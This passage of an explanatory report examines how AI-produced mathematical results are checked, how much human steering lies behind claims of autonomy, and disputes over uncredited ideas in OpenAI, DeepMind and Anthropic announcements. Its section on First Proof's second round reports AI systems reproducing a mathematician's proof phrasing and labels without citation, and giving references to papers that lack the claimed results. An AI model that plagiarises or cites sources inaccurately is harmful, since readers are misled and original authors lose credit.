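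Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains how OpenAI's counterexample works. It combines a group H with an abelian group D, on which H acts, into a larger group D ⋊ H. A Fourier transform gives

L(D ⋊ H) ≅ L^∞(D̂) ⋊ H,

where D̂ is the dual of D, the set of its homomorphisms into the unit circle. The right-hand side depends on D̂ only as a space with a measure and an action of H, so it ignores how the elements of D̂ multiply. In the same way, the cyclic group of order four and the product of two groups of order two both have a dual of four equally weighted points, although only the cyclic group has an element of order four. OpenAI's model chose two versions of D, one with elements of order four and one without, whose duals look the same to H. Because H itself has no elements of finite order except the identity, the two larger groups cannot be isomorphic.

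By mid-September J. L. Nielsen had posted a paper on PhilArchive, an online archive for philosophy, that called the disproof invalid. According to the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes in a Mastodon post, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, reported "two independent paths to failure", and formalized both obstructions in Lean without errors or gaps. Nielsen concludes that the conjecture "remains open".

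The fact that both sets of Lean code compile can't settle this dispute by itself. If Lean's logic is consistent and the checkers worked, no accepted theorem contradicts another. So either OpenAI's formal statement does not express the disproof, or Nielsen's obstructions do not apply to the groups in it. A critic should not expect to find a false step in an accepted proof, but may find a definition that is too weak. Suppose the formal version of property (T) were so loose that every group satisfied it. The theorem would then not be new, since mathematicians have long known many different ICC groups with the same algebra. A useful objection would therefore identify the faulty definition.

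Even a fatal flaw in OpenAI's proof would leave the conjecture false, because Zhou found a different counterexample with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's counterexample keeps H and D fixed and changes only the way H acts. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T) and isomorphic algebras, which is the point Nielsen denies. Zhou's disproof still relies partly on human readers, because Zhou used Lean only for selected parts and *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists a "conditional" formalization. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* records the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI's construction. OpenAI does not seem to have answered Nielsen publicly.

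### Checking a proof that stays private

A laboratory that wants others to confirm a theorem before it releases the proof can ask experts to read the proof in confidence. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that OpenAI did something similar with the unit-distance result, giving several mathematicians early access and publishing their reactions. Confidential review works for proofs written in prose as well as in Lean, but it takes up the experts' time, and everyone else has to trust their judgement.

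Another option is to publish the Lean statement and keep the proof private. For example, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* displays the formal statements of hard problems and which systems have solved them, but links to the proofs only when they are public. Anyone can examine the statement, but if the proof is private, outsiders have to trust whoever ran the checker.

A zero-knowledge proof removes most of that trust. It lets someone show that a computation ended in a certain result without revealing a private input. Here the public input is the theorem statement T, the private input is the Lean proof p, and the computation is the type check. The published certificate shows that

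there is a p such that typecheck(T, p) = true,

and reveals almost nothing else about p. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built the first such system for Lean, zkPi. Within four and a half minutes per theorem it could handle 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in Mathlib. It also lacks support for some features of Lean, including quotients, which Mathlib uses to construct the real numbers.

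Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, avoid this restriction by running an existing Lean checker, almost unchanged, inside a virtual machine that certifies its own execution. They tested it on elementary theorems. For n + m = m + n, they measured:

| Method | Time to make the certificate | Time to verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean alone, proof visible | None needed | 2.6 milliseconds | 61 KB |
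| Certified run, without zero knowledge | 2 minutes | 135 milliseconds | 5.62 MB |
| Certified run, with zero knowledge | 16 minutes | 276 milliseconds | 4.05 KB |

The final step, which hides the proof and shrinks the certificate, takes about 14 minutes here, and that time does not grow with the proof. The certified run takes longer for larger proofs, and in this example it took around 46,000 times as long as Lean's own check. At that ratio, a proof that Lean checks in an hour would need about five years on the same hardware. This theorem is tiny, so the ratio may not hold for large ones, and faster hardware would help, but a certificate for something like the 17-million-line Riemann proof looks far from feasible with this version.

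The software behind a certificate can also have bugs. Wang and colleagues recall that Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common form of cryptography. The security firm Trail of Bits then exploited errors in Google's code to produce a valid certificate for an even better algorithm that it did not have.

A private proof still needs a public statement and public definitions, so somebody must check that these express the intended theorem. Competitors can also learn from a certificate that the theorem can now be proved. In September, a garbled rumour of this kind led OpenAI to start its own run.

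### Whether style reveals who found the proof

None of these checks shows how anyone arrived at the proof. Lean, for example, would accept either of the two Connes disproofs regardless of how it was produced. The disproofs use the same general principle, and Zhou and OpenAI completed them independently at about the same time. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its system generated the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts. Zhou says that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex and a multi-agent system called Danus found most of the construction under Zhou's mathematical guidance, and that Zhou then reorganized and revised the material.

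The style of a proof might indicate its origin. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without seeing the original proofs. They compared the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions that each proof cites, using Jaccard similarity, the number of citations two proofs share divided by the number that appear in either. Three runs of one Claude model had an average similarity of 0.68 with each other and 0.37 with Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid. About 40% of the models' citations went to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. The pattern persisted when the prompts changed and also appeared in two newer models.

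This is good evidence that models cite differently from Euclid, but the study had no second human author for comparison, and two mathematicians might differ from each other just as much. Much of the gap also comes from the level of detail. The models had to list everything they used, including assumptions that Euclid leaves unstated, and Li and colleagues classified about 68% of the Claude proofs as following Euclid's logical path with finer or coarser citations. Length is no more reliable as a clue, because GPT-6 Astra averaged 375 words per proof, close to the 314 in Heath's text, while Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 702.

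The study also did not test steering, since no model received a hint or a human proof to rewrite. Style mostly reflects who wrote the final text, and that person or model may not have had the idea. For example, agents wrote every line of Lean in the MIP* = RE project, although people had proved the theorem years earlier. A mathematician can also rewrite a model's proof by hand.

The models departed further from Euclid as the propositions became harder. The share of Claude proofs that took a truly different route rose from 10% for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. Style might therefore be easier to see in research mathematics, but an open problem has no earlier human proof for comparison.

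## Forms of human steering and how to measure them

Checking a proof or examining its style does not show what people did to help the model. A claim that the model worked autonomously therefore depends on an account of the run and on which human acts the laboratory counts as help.

### Eight ways to influence a run

The table orders these acts roughly by how much mathematics a person has to contribute, not by how much they help. A choice that takes little mathematical skill can still determine whether a run succeeds.

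| Act | Example | Does "autonomous" normally exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | The First Proof organizers gave every entrant the same ten lemmas | No |
| Choosing a variant | Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved a problem for one family of groups, and staff then asked it about two more | No |
| Allotting computing power | OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes | No |
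| Suggesting a retry | OpenAI staff told a model to return to a strategy that had looked fruitful | Usage differs |
| Picking the best draft | DeepMind staff chose between two agents' answers | Usage differs |
| Passing on expert feedback | OpenAI asked a model to expand parts of a proof after experts had read it | Usage differs |
| Repairing the text | Mathematicians corrected small inaccuracies in Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems | Only if the repair changes the argument |
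| Supplying a lemma | Mathematicians proved one generalization of an Erdős problem, then asked a model for another | Yes |

Choosing the problem rarely counts against autonomy, since somebody has to tell the model what to prove. Choosing a variant of the problem and deciding how much computing power to use usually don't count against autonomy either, although both choices can carry information, such as a rumour that a problem is within reach.

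*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) uses a strict sense of autonomy in describing a system called Aria. In about 16 days, Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules of Iris, a library for proving programs correct. Starting the run was the only human action needed. Nobody inspected a goal, wrote a proof step or restarted the run. But the system included a driver program that assigned the lemmas and sent failed proofs to another agent for repair. Autonomy in this sense covers only what happens after launch, and a harness can contain advice that someone wrote beforehand.

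Other uses are looser. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper on eigenweights, certain constants in arithmetic geometry, as the work of Aletheia "without any human intervention". Staff asked for the eigenweights of one family of groups, saw a correct solution, and went on to two more families. A person also wrote the final text, because the mathematicians involved believe only people can be accountable for a paper. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) likewise calls its problem "solved autonomously", although a person working with ChatGPT turned the Lean proof into prose. Both descriptions cover how the AI found the argument but leave out the writing of the paper.

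According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), skeptics can maintain that people made every supervised discovery and used AI as a tool. The paper also points out that notions of autonomous discovery differ in how much existing mathematics the system receives. At one extreme, a hypothetical "MathZero" would start from the foundations alone and have to rediscover the rest, which is not what laboratories mean when they say that a model worked on its own.

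### The first round of First Proof

The first round of First Proof provides the best evidence of how these differences matter in practice. The organizers posted their ten lemmas on 5 February 2026 and kept their own proofs encrypted until releasing them just before midnight Pacific time on 13 February. They wrote on their website that a model should produce its proof autonomously, without relying on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of the problem.

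But nobody enforced this. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organizers call the first round an informal experiment and say they set no binding rules for how people should engage with the problems and did not grade the solutions. In *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) reported that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, asked him, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" Harvard's account of the project, Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, also says it could be hard to separate a model's own work from that of mathematicians guiding or coaxing it.

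Some entrants assumed that steering was necessary. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report that they "AI-solved" two of the problems, subject to an audit. The first lesson they list is that one prompt isn't enough.

The problems were also less secret than the organizers intended. A proof almost identical to the ninth problem's already existed, and the ninth was one of the two problems that public models solved in the organizers' trials. An archived website had a proof sketch for the first problem, but it does not seem to have helped, since the models failed to fill in its gaps.

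### OpenAI's account

A week after the deadline, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described how the company had worked. It ran an internal model on all ten problems "with limited human supervision", which included four kinds of help:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had appeared fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After experts had read some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them.
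- Staff set up an exchange between the model and ChatGPT to check, format and polish the proofs.
- For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts.

eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reported that the company had not fed the model any proof strategies. That is compatible with OpenAI's account if the strategies came from the model's own earlier attempts. Even so, a person who reads several failures and picks the promising one has made a mathematical judgement, and the model then starts from it.

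The model was also still in training. OpenAI researcher James R. Lee recalled that it could solve the ninth and tenth problems at the start, then the sixth as training went on, and the fourth two days after that. Staff were therefore retrying unsolved problems with newer versions of the model, but OpenAI does not say how many attempts each problem took.

OpenAI conceded that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation requires. It later added an appendix to its proofs with prompt patterns and examples that "aim to simulate our manual interactions". The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts and had tested their substitute for human prompting on only one of the proofs. If the substitute works, it shows that the model could have managed without a person prompting it, but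 not what the person typed in February.

### DeepMind's account

DeepMind's claim of "absolutely no human intervention" covers only the generation of the solutions. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed procedure. Staff pasted in the ten problems verbatim. One component of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, repeating until the checker accepts the solution or the system reaches a limit. A second model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, then checked the answers with a prompt that staff had fixed in advance and typeset those that passed. People read the results but did not ask the model to explain anything, even the parts they did not understand.

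The team published the raw prompts and outputs, the checking prompt and the experts' ratings, including dissenting ones. It emailed its solutions to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, and Mohammed Abouzaid, the lead organizer, later confirmed that the solutions existed by then. This is far better evidence than OpenAI could offer. The email makes it very unlikely that Aletheia copied the official solutions, and anyone can inspect the published exchanges for hints. But readers cannot tell from the files whether they are complete. The paper describes a limited study that does not represent all of Google's efforts on First Proof, so other attempts may have gone unreported.

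Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the word "autonomous" is unclear. If a reviewer asks the model to clarify a technical point and the model makes the argument more rigorous, they think the result could still count as autonomous, provided the full transcript is public and observers agree that the reviewer's questions contained no mathematical ideas. But it takes an expert to know which point to ask about, and First Proof was meant to show what models can do without an expert involved.

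They also read the rules as allowing people to select the best of several solutions, though they warn that this offers a "potentially huge performance advantage". They do not use "autonomous" quite consistently. They call another Google result on the tenth problem "not strictly autonomous" because two people sampled the model's outputs and joined the best ones. Yet the paper's headline figure of six problems solved autonomously also depends on human selection, because staff ran two versions of Aletheia and used their expertise to choose a preferred answer to each problem. The distinction is defensible because only joining outputs changes the text, but both methods require a person to recognize good mathematics.

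The published results make it possible to estimate how much the choice mattered. Both agents answered the same six problems, and both succeeded on the second, ninth and tenth. The other three were split:

| Problem | Agent A: model's check | Agent A: experts | Agent B: model's check | Agent B: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fixable, then revised | Correct | Correct | Misread the problem |
| 7 | Fixable, then revised | Critically flawed | Correct | Correct |
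| 8 | Correct | Inadequate | Correct | Correct, by 5 votes to 2 |

Agent A alone solved four problems and agent B alone solved five. Choosing between their drafts brought the total to six. An automatic rule would probably have done worse than the staff. If DeepMind had taken the draft with the better initial verdict from its checking prompt, it would have chosen correctly on problem 7 and wrongly on problem 5, with a tie on problem 8. This comparison is rough because the prompt wasn't designed to rank drafts.

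Problem 7 shows how much skill such a choice can take. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used both drafts to test an automated proof checker. The flawed draft's first argument contains a hidden fatal error, and its second argument relies on the first. To test whether the checker could find the error, the researchers cut the second argument and stated an assumption that specialists normally leave unsaid. Without these changes, the checker would probably have pursued a false objection or a later mistake.

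### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If a model succeeds on 2% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts, just over half in 35, and 87% in 100. A laboratory that made 100 attempts with this model and published a successful one could release the same proof as a laboratory whose model succeeds 87% of the time on the first try. Anyone using the weaker model would need 50 attempts on average, and a way to recognize the successful one.

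When a model makes many attempts at a proof, how the laboratory identifies the correct one affects the claim that the model worked autonomously. If the model writes in Lean and the formal statement is right, a program can reject the failed attempts, and the extra attempts just use more computing. If the model writes in prose, an expert may have to read dozens of plausible drafts to find the sound one, and the result then depends partly on the expert's judgement.

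The formula fails when attempts are not independent. If a model always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others, its average success rate is 2%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen problem still give only a 2% chance of solving it. An average over many problems therefore cannot replace a count for each one.

DeepMind reported its failures along with its successes in an earlier project. In December 2025 it ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. The agent returned 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could mark 200 of them right or wrong. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and another 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős had meant. The other 13, just under 2% of the 700 problems, correctly answered the intended question. Nine of the 13 repeated or located solutions already in the literature, and the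 remaining four were apparently the first solutions to all or part of a problem. Models have improved a great deal since then, but readers shown only the four successes would have learned little about the results on the other 696 problems.

OpenAI said that each of the ten results it released on 1 August 2026 cost less than $2,000 at a public model's prices. The same day, Willison (2026), a software blogger, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

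### Why bits and words are poor measures

One might try to measure steering by how much information people pass to the model. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of 64 drafts conveys at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Telling the model to look for a counterexample rather than a proof conveys at most one bit.

The single bit can matter far more than the six-bit choice among drafts. Connes's rigidity conjecture was false, so a model that spent every run trying to prove it would have failed. If someone had told it to look for a counterexample, it would have had a chance. The choice among drafts may contribute nothing to the proof's correctness, for instance if all 64 are correct and a person picks the most readable.

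The value of a hint depends on what the model would have done without it. Suppose a model looks for a counterexample in a fraction q of its runs, and those runs succeed with probability s while the others always fail. A hint that makes it look for a counterexample in every run raises its success rate from qs to s, a factor of 1/q. That factor is 2 if the model already looked for one in half its runs, and 1,000 if it did so in one run out of a thousand.

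A person can also guide a whole proof through small choices, without writing any mathematics. Suppose a person picks one of 64 drafts at each of ten stages, and the model builds its next drafts on the one chosen. Together the choices convey up to 60 bits of information. If only one draft at each stage leads to the proof, choosing at random would find the right path about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

Word counts have the same weakness, and so do statements that a proof is "90% AI". Tian and Narayanan argue that such a percentage has no stable meaning, because it can change depending on whether it measures time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps or originality. Contributions also depend on each other. For example, a model's lemma may depend on a person's reduction, and the rest of a person's proof may depend on that lemma. Tian and Narayanan add that a short lemma may deserve prominent disclosure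 if it removes the main obstacle.

A better measure would compare how often the same model snapshot succeeds with and without the intervention. That takes repeated runs, which outsiders cannot perform on an unreleased model. Without such runs, the exact words of each intervention are more useful than any total, because a specialist can at least judge whether those words gave the model the idea.

### Scales for grading human involvement

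Several groups have proposed scales instead. DeepMind's, which it modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, has three levels:

- **H, primarily human:** people supply the core mathematics, and any contribution from AI is minor.
- **C, collaboration:** people and AI both contribute something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** AI generates all the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention".

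A separate number from 0 to 4 gives the result's mathematical significance, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. DeepMind rated its eigenweights paper A2 (autonomous and publishable) and its best Erdős solution A1. Based on Alpöge's account of his work with Claude, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would presumably be rated C4. Keeping the two ratings separate prevents a theorem's fame from making the model look more independent than it was.

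*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same separation for science in general. Its scale of human intervention runs from 0 to 5, and it asks for separate reports on capability, reliability and the importance of the discovery. At the top level, the system has to identify important problems for itself, so a model that proves a conjecture somebody gave it does not qualify. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) has five levels for mathematics and machine learning, and notes that a researcher may use different levels for different tasks within one project. A single grade for the whole project would hide those differences.

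*From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (López-Corona, 2026) proposes a scale from L0 to L5 for how directly generated material enters the justification of a result. L0 means that nobody used a generative system. L1 covers clerical or literature support, L2 covers local calculations and examples, L3 covers proof search and decomposition, and L4 covers substantial proof generation followed by an audit. At L5, AI generates the result from end to end and people do little to reconstruct it.

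These scales agree on easy cases, such as a model that only searches the literature. A harder case is one in which a model writes every line of a proof, but only after a mathematician has read its failed attempts, noticed a promising strategy and told it to try that strategy again. OpenAI described a similar case in February.

| Standard | Likely grade | What the grade depends on |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof's rule | Probably not autonomous | Whether the suggestion helped the model isolate the core of the problem |
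| DeepMind's levels | A or C | Whether the suggestion was essential |
| López-Corona | L4 or L5 | How thoroughly people checked and reconstructed the proof afterwards |
| Tian and Narayanan | Direct prompting or interactive collaboration | Whether there was one brief suggestion or a sustained exchange |

DeepMind's levels depend on the most relevant question, but it can't be answered from the transcript of the successful run. The model might have returned to the strategy by itself in the next attempt, or not in a thousand. DeepMind does have a rule for the reverse case, where talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution of its own. That result counts as H, even if the research might not have happened without the AI. By the same reasoning, the retried proof would count as A, because the mathematician inspired the model without adding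 any mathematics, though many readers would find that too generous.

The L scale cannot reflect the suggestion, since the generated material plays the same part in the justification with or without it. A careful audit could even lower the grade from L5 to L4 even though the discovery was the same. That is reasonable for a scale about justification, but it means that L5 is a poor synonym for "autonomous".

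Tian and Narayanan rate separately who formulated the problem, how people and AI worked on the solution, who verified it, and who wrote it up, rather than giving a single grade. Their category of direct prompting allows brief follow-up prompts, so it could include a result that depended on one decisive hint. To compensate, they ask authors to describe the substantive pieces that AI helped develop, such as a lemma or a construction, where these can be separated. When they applied their scheme to recent work in information theory, they found eight results whose authors had not disclosed enough to show whether they came from a direct prompt or a longer exchange with the model.

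## Training data, retrieved papers and other people's unpublished work

Even if a full set of prompts shows that nobody at a laboratory gave the model a mathematical hint, the key idea could still be somebody else's. The model could have learned it in training or read it during the run without the staff noticing.

### Four ways an idea can reach a model

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text or completes tasks better. A model trained on a published paper may be able to use the paper's method even if it cannot quote any of the paper's sentences. An agent with access to the internet, or to a stored copy of it, can also open a paper during a run and work directly from the text.

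Users' conversations can enter training in several forms. A developer can train a model to predict the text of a chat, which makes the model more likely to repeat passages from it later. A developer can also have another model answer the users' questions and train on those answers, or turn a conversation into a practice problem. The practice problem may contain none of the user's sentences but still include the most valuable part of the conversation, such as a lemma the user had identified as necessary.

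The fourth route runs through people. Someone hears that a certain approach works and writes a prompt that points towards it.

| Route | Evidence it leaves | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers in the training data | Shared terms, labels or wording; a copy of the paper in the data | Anyone can compare the texts, but only the laboratory can search the data |
| Papers read during the run | Search queries, downloads and tool calls in the log | The laboratory |
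| Users' conversations used for training | The chats, the account settings, and a list of the data used for each snapshot | The user has the chats and settings; the laboratory has the list |
| A person who heard a rumour | Staff messages and the exact prompts | The laboratory, and whoever passed the rumour on |

Similarities between two proofs are the strongest evidence of borrowing when the mathematics does not explain them. Two people who solve the same problem may well need the same lemma, but they are unlikely to give it the same odd name or make the same mistake in a calculation.

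### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. His label "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, who had also publicized the finds, said the solutions came from the literature.

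Finding those papers was useful because some were old and hard to search for. The public correction was quick because Bloom could recognize the error and anyone could read the papers.

A case takes longer to sort out when no earlier paper contains the solution but one contains most of the method. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a system of agents that writes its proofs in Lean, tried more than 300 open Erdős problems and solved nine. In *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026), a set of expert comments on that work, Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich says that some of AlphaProof Nexus's solutions paralleled existing literature that nobody had identified as an approach to the problem. A search for the theorem would not find such a paper, so a specialist has to know the method and remember where it came from.

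### The complaints about OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI released ten results on 1 August 2026. Within days, mathematicians objected that two of the most exciting ones used recent ideas without proper credit, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

One of the two improves the upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of very high dimension. The proof depends on an argument that OpenAI presented as its own in the paper. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that he and a collaborator published the argument in 2016. He considers the omission deliberate and systematic, and says it points to research misconduct.

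The other result concerns sofic groups. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate every finite piece of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. To measure the error, mathematicians use the normalized Hamming distance between two permutations σ and τ of n points,

d(σ, τ) = (number of points i with σ(i) ≠ τ(i)) / n.

The imitation must preserve multiplication up to a small distance and send different group elements to permutations that differ at almost every point. Nobody knew whether every group was sofic until OpenAI's model constructed one that is not. The key step in the construction combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

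Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, objected mainly to the publicity. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper. But the press release had said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which the two papers contradict. OpenAI later changed the wording. A spokesperson said that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper that week.

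Miller's complaint is the more serious one because it concerns the proof itself. If the argument is the same, the paper should have cited him, however the model arrived at it. The omission may not have been deliberate, since a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without the source, and the staff who prepare the manuscript may not recognize it. But OpenAI had said that people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, so someone could have looked for earlier work. A list of the papers the model opened and a record of the literature searches staff made before release would help distinguish carelessness from intent.

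### Borrowed labels in First Proof's second round

The second round of First Proof produced a clearer case of borrowing. Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed Problem 2, a discrete geometry question that resembled one he had already solved and published. Three of the four AI systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Several solutions followed his phrasing, in places line by line. They reused his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite his paper. The organizers write in *First Proof Second Batch* that a similar submission from a human would have been flagged for plagiarism.

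The labels clearly came from Schwartz's paper, even without a statistical test. The solutions alone do not show whether the systems reproduced them from training or found the paper during the test, since the organizers allowed limited downloads, including PDFs of papers. Outsiders can check in this case because the organizers ran the systems themselves and committed to publishing the logs. If a log contains no download or search result with Schwartz's text, training is the likely source.

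Citation checks may also do little to catch such borrowing. The harnesses tried to check their citations, but the referees still found many failures, including references to papers that did not contain the claimed results. Noticing that a reference is missing is also a different task from checking whether the listed ones are accurate.

### Andreas Thom's chats

In September 2026 Thom asked about unpublished work that only he, a colleague and possibly OpenAI could see. The Verge's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work* describes him as the second mathematician to come forward, a few days after the Navier–Stokes dispute began.

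Thom and a colleague in Dresden had used ChatGPT for months to discuss the expander matching problem and extensions of his work with Gábor Kun, his co-author on the approach that OpenAI's model later used. (An expander is a network with few connections per point that is still hard to cut into separate parts.) After the August announcement, he emailed Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, to ask whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the model could access them while working. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened.

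Thom first publicly objected to Sellke's answer after OpenAI said, in the Navier–Stokes case, that it could not rule out a contribution from de-identified usage data. He now thinks Sellke's denial covered only direct access during the run, and he calls it dishonest. Sellke may have meant to rule out training as well and had good grounds for the denial, but he gave none. To rule out a contribution through training, someone would have had to check which data went into the model, including data derived from chats. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes Thom's demand that a categorical denial "must disclose the basis".

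The method also surprised Thom. Most researchers had expected progress from an approach based on quantum games, but the model used one that he and Kun had developed. This is some evidence of a leak, but its weight depends on how likely the model was to use that approach without his chats. The approach was already in print, and InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged relying heavily on the published work. A system that can make many attempts also has less reason than a person to avoid an unfashionable method. A step that appears in both the proof and the chats, but in no publication, would be much stronger evidence. Thom could look for such a step if he still has the chats.

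Thom switched off training on his account on 29 June, about a month before the announcement. According to OpenAI's instructions to users, the switch applies to new conversations, and the company may still train on a whole conversation if the user later rates an answer in it. The months of discussion before 29 June could therefore have been available for training, though this does not show that OpenAI selected them. Thom has not claimed to have proof. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI had not publicly answered his posts by 10 September.

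### The enzyme dispute

A similar dispute arose in biology that month. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system next to a repeating pattern of DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The company said its scientists had given only high-level direction. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

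Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says he saw the viral DNA pattern first. In a CNN report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) also traces his claim to his unpublished doctoral work.

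Anthropic answered that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). This denial is more useful than Sellke's because it separates training from staff access. It would be more useful still if Anthropic had specified the model version and the type of account that the Copenhagen team had used. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 to allow training on personal users' chats if they agree, so outsiders cannot assume that every version of Claude was trained without them.

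Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Testing that suspicion would require the prompts and the staff's earlier discussions, and the training data would help little. Independent discovery is also a stronger explanation here than in mathematics, where two groups trying to prove the same theorem can choose among many constructions. The pattern exists in viral DNA, so two groups that search the same databases for unusual repeats may both find it.

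### Tests for a particular text

Researchers have developed several ways to investigate whether a model was trained on a given text. A membership inference test usually starts from how well the model predicts the text. For a text x of T tokens, the average loss is

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all T tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing those before it. A low loss suggests that the model has met the text before. But a model also predicts simple or conventional prose well, so better tests compare the loss with that of another model that did not have the text.

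Researchers usually summarize such a test's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. A large model is typically trained on each text only once or a few times, and many texts outside the training set overlap with texts inside it. Some apparent successes arose because the two groups of texts came from different periods, so the test was detecting dates.

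A stronger method trains many comparison models, some with the text and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, and the AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. Nobody outside a large laboratory could afford to repeat this for one of today's strongest models.

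To see what such accuracy means in a dispute, suppose that there is a 5% chance that a draft was in the training data. Suppose too that a test flags 30% of the texts that were there and 10% of those that were not. If the test flags the draft, the chance rises to

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 14%.

If it does not, the chance falls only to about 4%. Neither result would settle an argument. The 10% is itself doubtful in practice. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that knowing the rate of false alarms for a text would require a version of the model trained without that text.

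Planted markers avoid this problem. Before sharing a draft, its author picks one of N possible strings at random and inserts it. Later, somebody ranks all N strings by the model's loss, lowest first. If the draft was never in the training data, the inserted string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/N. With a thousand strings, the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%.

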